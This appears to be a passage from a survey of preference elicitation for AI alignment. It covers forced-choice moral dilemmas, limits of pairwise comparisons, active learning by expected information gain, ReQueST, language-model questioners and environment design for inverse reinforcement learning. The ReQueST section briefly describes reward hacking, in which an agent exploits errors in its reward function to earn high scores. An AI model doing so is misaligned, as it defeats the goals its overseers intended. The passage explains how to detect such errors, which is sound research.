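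Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a page that users could visit after their 13 decisions. It had a slider for each of the nine factors, with equal treatment in the middle, and 585,531 people moved at least one. Equal treatment was the most common setting for gender and fitness, which fits the weak preferences in the dilemmas, but not for age, legality, species or number of lives. The two methods clearly disagreed only on social status, where users favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but asked for equality on the slider.

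However, each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own decisions instead of in the middle, and this may have pulled the final settings towards those decisions. The evidence is therefore fairly clear that people lean one way on gender, fitness and status when forced to choose, but don't want a car to do so. It is much less clear for age. About 80 percent of participants in Bigman and Gray's main study wanted children and elderly people treated equally, while the slider settings favoured the young. A designer who had used only one of these methods would not have known that the answer depended on the method.

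### What two options leave out

Besides equal treatment, a forced choice can exclude compromises and solutions that the designer did not think of, though people often look for them. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 307 two-option dilemmas, about half adapted from film plots and the rest from situations an AI system might face. They gave each dilemma a compromise option, which keeps something from both sides, and a "reframed" option, which changes the terms of the conflict, for example by involving someone the dilemma had ignored. Five people judged each dilemma, with the options in random order.

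One of the two added options was the most popular choice in about 61 percent of dilemmas (the compromise in 36 percent and the reframed option in 25 percent). That is about 11 points above the 50 percent expected if people chose at random, and the new options, unlike the original two, had to ease the conflict. Only 31 people took part across the two- and four-option versions, and different people answered each, so the study can't show who switched. Participants rarely wanted a compromise when someone's safety was at stake.

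Choi and colleagues also cite larger and more direct evidence. In an earlier experiment on war dilemmas, 71 percent of 1,745 participants chose an intermediate option at least once. Another study found that people became less willing to divert the trolley once they could choose to sacrifice themselves. Adding an option can therefore change how people see the original ones, so someone who prefers A to B may no longer do so when C is also available.

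Extra options can also make an answer more informative. Suppose a third patient, (4, 13), joins (5, 10) and (2, 16). Choosing the third patient over the first implies that w1/w2 is below 3, and choosing the third over the second implies that it is above 1.5, so one answer sets both limits. Whether the dilemma should include a compromise depends on the decision the learner will eventually face. For example, a compromise is often possible when a hospital divides its budget, but not when it must give a single kidney to one of two patients.

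Some values do not show up in pairwise choices at all. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) describes people who hold several priorities at once, some of which concern a whole policy rather than any single case. Suppose a policy must allocate two equally useful goods between your relative and a stranger, and you give a weight of 0.9 to equality and 0.1 to helping your family.

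| Allocation | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both to the relative | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Both to the stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

You want your relative and the stranger to get one good each. But if someone asks only who should get the first good, equality favours whoever won't get the second, and that could be either person. The two possibilities cancel out, so you choose your relative because of your slight preference for family, and you answer the question about the second good the same way. A learner that takes these answers at face value will conclude that you care only about family and give your relative both goods, for a total of 0.10 out of a possible 0.95.

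Flanigan and Si prove that in cases like this, no number of pairwise choices can identify the weight on equality. They assume that people consider equally everything that might happen in the other cases. Someone who knew that the stranger had already received the first good could answer the second question properly, so a designer may be able to avoid the problem by describing what has happened so far or by asking people to compare whole policies.

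A forced choice can also hide that a person is torn. Flanigan and Si distinguish conflict, such as having to choose between saving your mother and saving a thousand strangers, from indifference, such as choosing whether a trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich. Someone who has to answer might toss a coin in both cases, and the learner would see no difference. The researchers found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, in 18 of the 20 interviews about kidney allocation they examined.

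To test how forcing undecided people to choose affects what a learner infers, they simulated people who cared about five features to different degrees and gave them several ways of choosing when undecided. Some tossed a coin, some looked only at the feature they cared about most, and some favoured the candidate most like themselves. The learner's estimates of how much people cared about each feature were off by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. The resulting decisions lost little on average, between 0.5 and 2.6 percent of the value at stake, but lost between 17 and 39 percent in the worst cases.

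Allowing "undecided" as an answer made the learned weights much more accurate. At a moderate level of indecision, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2. It was 0.16 when people had to choose, even though their choices followed exactly the noise model that the learner assumed, and 0.34 when the learner discarded undecided answers. The organ example shows why. A person who can't decide between (5, 10) and (2, 16) probably has a ratio close to 2, which is more precise than knowing only that it lies above or below 2. Letting people say which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some noise, but real people may press "undecided" to avoid the effort of thinking.

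### Starting from an unfinished story

A designer who adds a compromise or an "undecided" button still has to know which considerations to build into the dilemma, and Liao and Muller's unfinished stories can help identify them. They tried their method with six volunteers and in a short group workshop. People who discussed the robot-nanny story in an interview explained their choices, while those who wrote an ending spent more time on what happened afterwards. The workshop group, whose members might not have agreed on a single robot, instead listed the features the shop should offer.

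The researchers then grouped the responses into values by hand. Some of these values, like trust and accountability, appear on standard lists, but others were specific to childcare, including the family's language and habits and the child's social development. A designer working from a general list could easily have missed the childcare values.

In another of their stories, the owner of an apple orchard had to choose between robot pickers and migrant workers. Participants refused to accept that choice. One solution they offered was to employ people for the most expensive varieties and use robots for the rest, an answer that a forced-choice survey would not have allowed.

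Liao and Muller did not test the next step, turning such material into sharper scenarios. After reading several stories about a grandmother's language, for example, a designer might ask parents to choose between a robot that speaks that language but is sometimes late and one that is always punctual but speaks only English. The stories are also not neutral. The nanny story ends with the parents copying the remaining settings from their friends, a detail the researchers included to make people think about what others value.

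Six volunteers can raise a consideration, but they are too few to show how common it is. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a similar process, with a chatbot interviewing a representative sample of 500 Americans. It asked them how an AI system should respond to three deliberately divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot turned each person's answers into a card describing what they thought mattered in that situation, such as helping the girl find someone with more life experience to talk to. Participants then saw pairs of cards and judged which value was wiser in that context.

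The forced choices therefore came last and were between considerations that the participants had raised. Afterwards, 89.1 percent felt that the process had represented them well. This measures satisfaction, and a chatbot that puts people's views into flattering words might score highly without being accurate. The comparisons also show only which of two considerations people think is wiser, whereas the choices between patients measured how much of one consideration people would give up for the other.

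## How does a learner decide what to ask next?

A designer can work out by hand which pair of patients to show someone next if the patients are described by only two features, such as waiting time and life-years gained. With ten features there are far too many pairs for that, so the designer must either pick pairs at random or let the learner choose. Letting the learner choose its next example is called *active learning*. In elicitation, the learner uses a person's answers so far to select the next question.

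*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) examines people who score options by adding up weighted features, as in the organ example. In theory, learning the weights from noisy choices is generally hard when the learner can't choose the questions, but efficient when it can.

### What an answer is worth

To choose well, a learner has to score each question before it hears the answer. The usual score is *expected information gain* (EIG), which is how much an answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty on average. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over all the possibilities and p is the probability of each. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If θ is what the learner wants to know about the person, x is a question and y is the answer, then

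EIG(x) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)]

where E is the average over the answers the person might give. In other words, it is the uncertainty now minus the uncertainty the learner expects to have afterwards. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, trace the measure to the statistician Dennis Lindley's work in the 1950s.

If the learner assigns equal probability to a person being the consequentialist or the deontologist from the trolley problem, it has one bit of uncertainty about which one they are.

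| Would the two choose differently? | Wrong answers | Uncertainty left | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | any rate | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Yes | none | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Yes | 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Yes | 20% | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |

In the third row, the answer leaves the learner 90 percent sure, so 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain (−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1). Doubling the error rate to 20 percent roughly halves the value of an answer. If the errors are independent, a learner needs 2.4 such questions on average to be 98 percent sure at a 10 percent error rate, and 4.8 at 20 percent.

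The same quantity can also be written as

EIG(x) = H(y) − E[H(y | θ)]

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is to the learner, and the second measures how unpredictable it would still be to someone who already knew θ. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of a game in which the learner has to guess a famous person and so far knows only that he is a man born in the twentieth century. The learner has almost no idea whether he is European (0.97 bits), but anyone who knew the name could usually say (0.17 bits), so the answer is expected to provide 0.80 bits of information about who he is. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as unpredictable (0.89 bits), but knowing the name hardly helps (0.88 bits), so the answer is expected to provide only 0.01 bits. A learner that considered only how unpredictable the answers were would rate the two questions about equally.

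### Why informative questions tend to be hard

The trolley example assumed a fixed error rate. Under the noisy-choice model, however, people make more mistakes the closer the options are in value, and a learner often chooses to ask about these close calls.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, imagine a household robot trying to learn how fast its owner wants it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. A robot that only tries to rule out half the possibilities may ask whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody could tell apart. Volume removal, a popular method at the time, had an extreme form of this flaw. Bıyık and colleagues proved that it gives the highest possible score to a question with two identical options.

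Expected information gain avoids this because it subtracts the person's own uncertainty. Suppose a speed loses one unit of value for every metre per second it is away from the owner's favourite, and the owner's reliability, b, is 1. Choosing between 4.9 and 5.1 tests whether the favourite is above or below 5, and so does choosing between 2.5 and 7.5. But the values of 4.9 and 5.1 never differ by more than 0.2, so even an owner whose favourite is 1 picks the better one only 55 percent of the time. The answer gives about 0.007 bits of information, compared with about 0.74 bits for the choice between 2.5 and 7.5. In simulations and a study with real users, Bıyık and colleagues found that questions chosen by information gain were easier to answer and that the robot learned faster.

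Wide gaps between options mainly help at the start. Suppose the robot has narrowed its owner's favourite speed down to 4.8 or 5.2. If the favourite is 5.2, it is 2.3 away from 7.5 and 2.7 away from 2.5. The option 7.5 is closer by only 0.4, so the owner will choose it just 60 percent of the time. Moving the options further apart makes no difference, because both distances grow equally. The best remaining question gives 0.03 bits, and the robot would need about 50 such questions to be 98 percent sure.

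A learner that already knows the easy things about someone has mostly hard questions left, and it can't always avoid them. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that recovering a person's preferences exactly requires observing decisions arbitrarily close to the point where the person would switch from one option to the other. Those decisions are probably also the hardest to make.

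Options can also be too far apart. Someone whose preferred speed is 5 metres per second may have no clear opinion about whether standing still is better than moving at 10. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) therefore models answers as noisier when the options are further from the person's ideal. The resulting method favours pairs a moderate distance apart, though this relies on the model's assumption that people answer such pairs more reliably.

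To decide when the learner should stop asking, Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, such as for the time it takes to answer, and subtract it from the question's information gain. The learner stops when even the best question has a negative score. If the penalty is equivalent to 0.05 bits, the robot should stop once every remaining question would yield less than that, even if it still doesn't know whether its owner prefers 4.8 or 5.2.

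A learner often doesn't need to resolve all its uncertainty about a user's values. *VISTA* (2026), a method for adapting language models to individual users, scores survey questions by how much they should reveal about the answers it has to predict later, and ignores any other uncertainty. It also stops asking questions earlier for some users than for others.

These learners choose one question at a time, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. Bıyık and colleagues show that, for a finite set of questions, a learner choosing greedily needs at most about three times as many questions as the best sequence to gather 95 percent of the information that sequence would provide.

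### ReQueST: inventing the situation

A question about a robot's speed is easy to write because speed is a single number. Inventing an informative situation on a road is much harder, because most combinations of positions and movements make no sense. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* presents ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), an algorithm for inventing such situations. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a few seconds of driving.

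ReQueST first has an agent act in the training environment, at random in most of the experiments, without anyone judging what it does. The algorithm uses records of this behaviour to train a *generative model*, which estimates how likely each starting state is and what will follow from each action. The model can estimate the probability p(τ) of any trajectory τ, including one that never happened. If the states are images, the algorithm also learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers, which makes it easier to search for new images.

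Next, ReQueST searches for the trajectory with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J measures how useful the user's answer would be. The second term rewards realism, and λ sets its weight. The user then labels each step of the trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels. Each label has a fixed reward, so the predictions amount to a learned reward function.

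Ideally, J would measure how much the user's answer would improve the final agent's performance. Calculating this would mean considering every possible trajectory, so ReQueST uses four substitutes and creates one trajectory for each. The last column of the table comes from the racing game videos in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019). In this game, the car should stay on the road and keep reaching new parts of it.

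| What the trajectory maximises | Reason for asking about it | Example from the racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the reward | The answer is likely to change the predictions | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | The networks may have mistaken bad behaviour for good | The car follows the road round a bend |
| Predicted penalty | Normal training data contain few unsafe examples | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
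| Novelty | Early estimates of uncertainty are unreliable | The car stands still |

ReQueST measures uncertainty by how much the networks disagree. If each network counts as an equally likely hypothesis, this disagreement equals the expected information gain from a single label. The second aim guards against *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns high scores by exploiting errors in its reward function. ReQueST looks for such errors before any agent acts, so the user can correct them. The user also sees the behaviour that the networks score highest and lowest, and can stop once both look right. An agent starts work only after that, using the generative model to plan ahead and the learned rewards to compare plans.

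When λ is zero, realism carries no weight, so the algorithm can show the user trajectories that are physically impossible, that make no sense to a person, or that the agent will never encounter. A very high λ rules out the unusual situations that make invented questions worthwhile. The best setting varied across the three test tasks. An intermediate value worked best for recognising handwritten digits. In the racing game, ReQueST did best when it could show only trajectories that were possible under the generative model.

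The third task was navigating to a goal without entering a trap. With λ at zero, ReQueST recognised 100 percent of unsafe states, while the rival methods' agents failed 75 percent of the time. However, a chart in Leike and Reddy's account shows the ReQueST agent reaching the goal roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time.

All three tasks used simulated users, who labelled states according to the true reward function. In the navigation task, every question was about a point on a map, and a simulated user can label any point correctly, even one an agent is very unlikely to reach. A real person might not know how to label an impossible road scene, so these results probably understate the value of realism.

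ReQueST also can't ask about something its generative model can't represent. In the digit task, the comparison method could ask only about the digits 5 to 9, and the test used 0 to 4. ReQueST did much better because it could generate pictures of the missing digits, but its model had already trained on unlabelled images of all ten. The choice of questions also mattered. In all three tasks, ReQueST learned faster or ended up with better results than a method that drew random examples from the same generative model.

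### Letting a language model write the questions

A language model's training text covers a huge range of situations, so the model can write questions without first training on records of a particular environment. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this *generative active task elicitation*. They instructed GPT-4 to question people in one of three ways: inventing examples for them to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open-ended ones. The model was given the conversation so far, so it could follow up on earlier answers. It then used the transcript to predict the person's judgements on new cases.

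The experiment had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which online articles someone would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Each person spent up to five minutes answering questions or, in a comparison group, describing their preferences in a short paragraph. For the articles, two more comparison groups rated real articles that a program had picked either at random or for variety.

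Questioning people improved the model's predictions in all three subjects, though for email addresses only the invented examples had a statistically significant effect. Yes-or-no questions did better than written paragraphs in all three, although the difference for the stolen bread could have been due to chance. For articles, open-ended questions did clearly better than having people rate real articles. Participants generally found answering questions no more tiring than writing a paragraph, and often less tiring.

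A written description of a rule can mislead because people don't think of every case, and a concrete example can bring up the exceptions. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Each combination of method and subject had only 20 to 30 participants, too few to rank the three kinds of question with confidence. GPT-4 also chose its questions without any calculation of how useful the answers would be.

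Choudhury and colleagues added that calculation. In their method, BED-LLM, a language model lists hypotheses that fit the answers so far and proposes several questions. A program then estimates how each hypothesis would affect the answers and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. In games of twenty questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over telling the model to ask informative questions. When the task was to guess a celebrity, the success rate of the model Mistral Large rose from 19 to 91 percent. It reached only 36 percent when the model had the same candidate questions but used its own judgment to pick the most informative one. All the models dated from 2024, so the gap may be different for current ones.

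Language models also simulated the people answering, both in these games and in a second test about tastes in films. *TO-GATE* (2025), which trains a model to avoid ineffective questions, also relies on conversations simulated by GPT-4 and lists this as a limitation. Li and colleagues had found that simulated people were a good substitute for real participants on articles and email addresses, but not on the ethics of stealing bread.

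### Showing people what the learner thinks

Other researchers have tried to make the questions easier by telling people what the learner has understood. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a chatbot that shows people varied examples of an agent's behaviour, guesses the reasons for their judgements, and suggests others. For example, if someone calls an apple-picking agent respectful for staying in its own orchard, the chatbot might suggest also considering whether the agent picks up litter. The system then asks about the cases it is least sure of. In tests with 21 people defining respect and nine judging the ethics of self-driving cars, it captured individual views significantly more accurately than simpler systems. But its suggestions can also give people reasons they didn't already have, so some of the views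 it captured may have come from the system itself.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) is about robots learning from people who demonstrate a task but overlook part of it. An owner showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from a person. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about the person, and explains what it is unsure about. It then asks its owner to compare two movements that differ in how close they come to the person. In a study with 12 participants, better-targeted questions and explanations each improved what the robot learned after ten questions, and using both helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. However, the researchers told the robot which feature was missing, so the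 study doesn't test whether it could work that out itself.

Directing people's attention can also hurt learning. In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, learning with explanations peaked early and then got worse. The simulated people considered only the feature the robot had mentioned, so the robot could not learn from their answers how to balance it against the others. One real participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the feature.

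In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct the learner directly. To narrow down what may have driven a choice, their method has a language model suggest reasons for choosing various options, then condenses these into ten named dimensions, such as "social harmony" for moral dilemmas or "emotional depth" for films. The learner estimates how much weight a person gives each dimension and puts these estimates into words. After each of 20 choices, some participants saw three statements about what the learner had inferred. One group could confirm or remove each statement, and another could change its strength on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love".

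The study had 450 participants for moral dilemmas and 449 for films. Restricting the learner to the named dimensions, rather than to ten random ones, made its predictions more accurate by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. The table shows what people's edits added to that.

| Type of edit | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove a statement | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
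| Change its strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Edits helped most when the learner had seen only a few choices. In the one case where they didn't improve accuracy, participants still clearly preferred the summary based on their edits. People may like a description of themselves because they helped to write it, so their approval can't replace a test on new choices. The study didn't use adaptively chosen questions, which Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest as a next step.

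### When choosing the questions stops helping

An active learner bases each question on earlier answers, so misleading answers may lead to poor questions. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, point out that the method relies on three assumptions that may not hold for moral preferences: the person's preferences are stable, the learner's model can represent how the person decides, and the answers contain limited noise.

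They tested what happens when each assumption fails by simulating people who compared options with 3 to 15 features. They evaluated two active learners against one that asked random questions, for up to 50 questions. The first active learner always asked about the pair closest to its current estimate of the person's point of indifference. The second, a Bayesian learner, chose questions to maximise information gain.

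People often work out what they think about an unfamiliar dilemma while answering questions about it. In one kidney-allocation study, many participants weighted features differently from one session to the next. Keswani and colleagues simulated people whose way of deciding changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some began by weighing every feature and then looked only at the most important one, some did the reverse, and others switched to completely new weights.

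With five features, the Bayesian learner usually recovered from a change in preferences. When people simplified their preferences after ten questions, it outperformed random questioning again within about ten more. With ten features and a later change, both active learners often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, because they had used their early questions to refine an estimate of preferences the person no longer had. They would recover given enough questions, but active learning is usually used when the number of questions is limited.

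The learners assumed that people add up weighted features. A real person might favour patients over 50 without caring about their exact age, or care more about a patient's dependents if the patient is young. They might also consider something the learner has no record of. When these departures from the learner's assumption were small, active learning kept its advantage over random questions. As they grew, the advantage shrank or disappeared, because the question that best separates two wrong explanations may reveal little about the right one. Simulated people who followed simple if-then rules were sometimes harder to predict with active learning than with random questions.

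The active learners' advantage over random questioning depended on the amount of noise and where it came from. In one simulation, people had fixed weights but made mistakes, mostly when two options were close. The noisy-choice model describes this kind of noise, and the Bayesian learner did better than random questioning even when there was a lot of it. The other active learner, which kept asking about close calls, lost its advantage as noise increased. In another simulation, the weights varied from question to question. At almost every noise level, neither active learner did better than random questioning.

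Active learning therefore works if there are few features, if preferences change early or only a little, if the model is roughly right, and if the noise is in people's answers and not in their values. Keswani and colleagues suggest some remedies for when these conditions fail, such as giving less weight to early answers or allowing features to interact. Most of these remedies require the designer to know in advance which assumption will fail. Since the people were simulated, the results show how active learning can go wrong but not how often it does.

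A designer can partly guard against a wrong model by mixing in random questions and checking how well the learner predicts the answers. If the learner does well on the questions it chose but badly on the random ones, its model is probably wrong. Answers to the random questions also remain useful if the designer later changes the model, whereas answers to questions chosen for one model may be poor training data for another.

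## How can an environment be designed so that behaviour reveals a goal?

A learner can choose the environment in which it observes people acting, just as it can choose the next question when people are answering questions. An *environment* is everything about a task except what the person wants: the places, the possible moves and where each move leads. A designer can change it by moving a wall, closing a road or making a floor more slippery.

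### What one environment can't show

Suppose a maze has three goals, all worth the same to the person walking through it. From the entrance, the person always goes to the nearest one, so a learner could watch a hundred more walks and never find out about the other two. If a wall blocks the way to the first goal, the person goes to the second, and if another wall blocks the way to that one, the person goes to the third.

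Starting the person at different points in the same maze could also expose all three. But even a complete record of what someone does from every starting point may still not show which places they value, because a choice depends both on what a place is worth in itself and on where it leads. Suppose a woman can walk through a park to a library or along a road to a café. From how often she takes each route, the learner can work out that the park route has an advantage of 3, but not whether she likes the park, the library or both.

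Now suppose building work swaps the exits, so that the park leads to the café and the road leads to the library, and the advantage of the park route falls from 3 to 1. Let p be how much she prefers the park to the road, and q be how much she prefers the library to the café. Then p + q = 3 before the change and p − q = 1 after it, so p is 2 and q is 1. We couldn't have worked out these values from either layout alone.

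Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general version of this. They assume that the person follows the noisy-choice model and that the observer knows exactly how often the person takes each action in every state. The observer can then pick any number v(s) for each state s, and the reward function

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

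will explain the behaviour perfectly. Here π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that this leads to state s′. The sum runs over all the states s′. λ measures how random the person's choices are, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. The number v(s) stands for everything the person can expect to gain from state s onwards, and behaviour in one environment does not reveal it.

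A maze with 49 squares and five actions has 245 unknown rewards, one for each action in each square. Behaviour reveals the probability of each action, but the five probabilities in a square add up to 1, so they provide only four independent numbers, or 196 for the whole maze. That leaves 49 unknowns, one for each square. A second layout provides another 196 independent numbers. Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different environments determine the whole reward function except for a constant added to every reward, which no behaviour can reveal. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions for two and for three environments.

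These results depend on the person's choices being noisy. How often someone picks the option they think is worse shows how much worse they think it is. If they never picked it, their choices would show only which option they think is best.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that no number of environments will reveal a person's preferences about things they cannot influence, such as the weather. A driver may hate rain, but they cannot stop it by driving differently, so the dislike itself has no effect on their driving. To detect it, a designer would have to give the driver a way to avoid the rain.

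Many reward functions can fit the behaviour seen in a single environment, and Rawat and Rust explain that each learning algorithm has its own principle for picking one. Ng and Russell's original method, for instance, picked one under which the expert's behaviour scores higher than every alternative by a margin. The chosen function may predict behaviour well in the same environment but fail once something changes. Economists know this problem from Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so a model fitted to the old rules can mislead.

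### Choosing where to put the walls

If demonstrations in two environments reveal more than demonstrations in one, the learner still has to choose the environments. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024), the learner picks an environment from a given set and an expert carries out the task there. The learner then updates its beliefs about the reward function, using all the demonstrations so far, before choosing the next environment. Amin and colleagues had also let a learner choose tasks, but their learner saw what the expert would do from every state, whereas this one sees only the path the expert takes.

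The learner picks the environment T that achieves

max over T, min over π, of E[V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)]

R is a candidate reward function, and E is the average over the candidates, weighted by how probable the learner thinks each one is. V*(R, T) is the best score that any policy could achieve in environment T if R were the true reward function, and V(π, R, T) is the score of policy π. The difference is the *regret*, or what the learner loses by not knowing what the person wants. For each environment, the learner finds the policy with the lowest average regret. It then chooses the environment where that policy's average regret is highest. Kleine Buening and colleagues call this objective *maximin Bayesian regret*.

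Suppose the learner knows that a goal worth 1 is at A and believes that another goal worth 1 is at either B or C, with equal probability. There is time to reach only one of the three places.

| Maze | Best score with full knowledge | The learner's best plan | Average score | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C all open | 1 | go to A | 1 | 0 |
| Wall around A | 1 | go to B or C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
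| Walls around A, B and C | 0 | anything | 0 | 0 |

The learner chooses the second maze, where the expert's path will show whether the goal is at B or C. It avoids the third because no one can score there, with or without full knowledge. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that unsolvable environments therefore generally have regret close to zero.

The objective also gives no weight to uncertainty that doesn't affect behaviour. If no available maze allowed anyone to reach C in time, the learner would not use a demonstration to find out what C was worth. When the highest regret in the set falls to zero, the average of the remaining candidates leads to optimal behaviour in every environment in the set, but not necessarily in environments outside it.

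### Three goals in three rounds

ED-BIRL, the first algorithm based on this objective, combines environment design with *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*. It samples candidate reward functions, favouring those that make the observed behaviour most probable under the noisy-choice model.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested ED-BIRL on a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, where the learner could add, remove or move obstacles. The expert was a program that earned 1 for a goal and −1 for lava, and it demonstrated the task twice in each maze. After three rounds (six demonstrations), ED-BIRL had found all three goals and most of the lava. In a second version of the maze, it found all the goals but only some of the lava.

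A learner that watched the expert in one fixed maze found only the nearest goal. Random mazes, in which each square had a 30 percent chance of containing an obstacle, also failed to reveal all three goals. Some had no solution, and in others the same goal was still nearest. In the second version, eight random mazes were not enough, even though the researchers had ruled out layouts that walled the expert in. These examples come from individual mazes, so they don't show how often random layouts would fail.

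ED-BIRL requires too much computation for large problems, so the researchers also built ED-AIRL, which is based on *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*. This method trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an imitator's, then derives the reward function from that network. ED-AIRL estimates a separate reward function from each environment and a joint one from all of them. It then picks the environment where the joint estimate does worst when judged by the separate ones.

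The tests covered a maze with continuous movement and three simulated bodies: a one-legged hopper, a running "half-cheetah" and a jointed swimmer. Each task had 20 environments for demonstrations and ten others for testing. The mazes differed in their walls, while the other environments differed in gravity or body shape. Every method received 50 demonstrations from expert programs trained for the task. The table gives average scores in the test environments, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

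| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning, chosen environments (ED-AIRL) | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Reward learning, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Reward learning, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copying the expert's actions, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Choosing environments worked better than picking them at random in the maze and on Swimmer, but not on Hopper or HalfCheetah. Even in the maze, the evidence is weaker than the gap between 71 and 53 suggests, because the average for random environments came from five runs and had a standard error of 12. The advantage over a single environment is more consistent. In the maze, the learner that saw demonstrations in only one layout did not improve significantly with more of them, while ED-AIRL improved steadily up to about 25 demonstrations.

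On Swimmer, copying the expert's actions beat every method that learned a reward function. The copied movements kept working when gravity or the body changed, so working out the goal behind them added little. Environment design is useful when a change in the environment requires different behaviour.

One of the 20 demonstration mazes was deliberately useless because the expert could not move in it, and ED-AIRL avoided it in all five runs. But choosing environments well took a lot of computation. A run with five rounds on one of the simulated bodies took between half a day and a full day on one machine, so a human expert, unlike a program, would need several appointments.

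### Choosing environments by what they would add

Kleine Buening and colleagues gave no guarantee of how quickly their method learns. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), which two of the three co-wrote, provides one for its own method. This method measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to small changes in each part of the reward function. If behaviour barely responds to one part, demonstrations in that environment reveal little about it. The learner picks the environment that would add the most information relative to what it already knows.

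Suppose previous demonstrations have provided 20 units of information about the value of a northern goal and 2 about a southern one. One maze would add 5 units about the north, and another would add 1 unit about the south. The learner picks the second maze because it would increase the information about the southern goal by half, while the first would increase the information about the northern goal by only a quarter. In general, the information is represented by matrices. If H is the information gathered so far and H(P) is what environment P would add, the gain is the largest eigenvalue of H^(−1/2) H(P) H^(−1/2). Unlike this measure, the expected information gain used to choose questions averages over possible answers.

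How strongly behaviour responds depends on the true reward function, which the learner doesn't know at the start. The method therefore begins with a warm-up that goes through all the environments in turn. The learner starts choosing environments only after the warm-up has produced a reliable estimate.

Villin and colleagues proved that after n rounds, the loss in the worst environment of the set is at most proportional to 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The error in the estimated reward function shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, as sampling errors usually do. But the loss grows with the square of that error, which gives the 1/n rate. The number of available environments affects only the length of the warm-up. In an environment outside the set, an extra error may remain if behaviour there depends on something that none of the available environments reveals.

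The researchers tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes, using one demonstration per round. Without a warm-up, the learner did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that went through the mazes in turn did after 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. The guarantee covers the method with the warm-up, but the fivefold saving came from leaving the warm-up out. In another experiment, longer warm-ups always gave worse results, although using a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up raised the loss by only about 15 percent.

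How much a learner gains by choosing its environments depends on which ones are available. When every environment revealed the same things, choosing made no difference, and when they all differed from one another about equally, the learner visited them almost in turn. Choosing helped most in uneven sets, where some environments largely duplicated each other and others were unusual. After 100 demonstrations from such sets, the researchers tested the learners on 1,000 new environments and recorded the worst loss.

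| How the learner picked environments | Worst loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
| By information, without a warm-up | 12.6 |
| By information, after a warm-up | 13.6 |
| By regret, as Kleine Buening and colleagues proposed | 16.5 |
| In turn | 19.6 |
| Always the same one | 24.4 |

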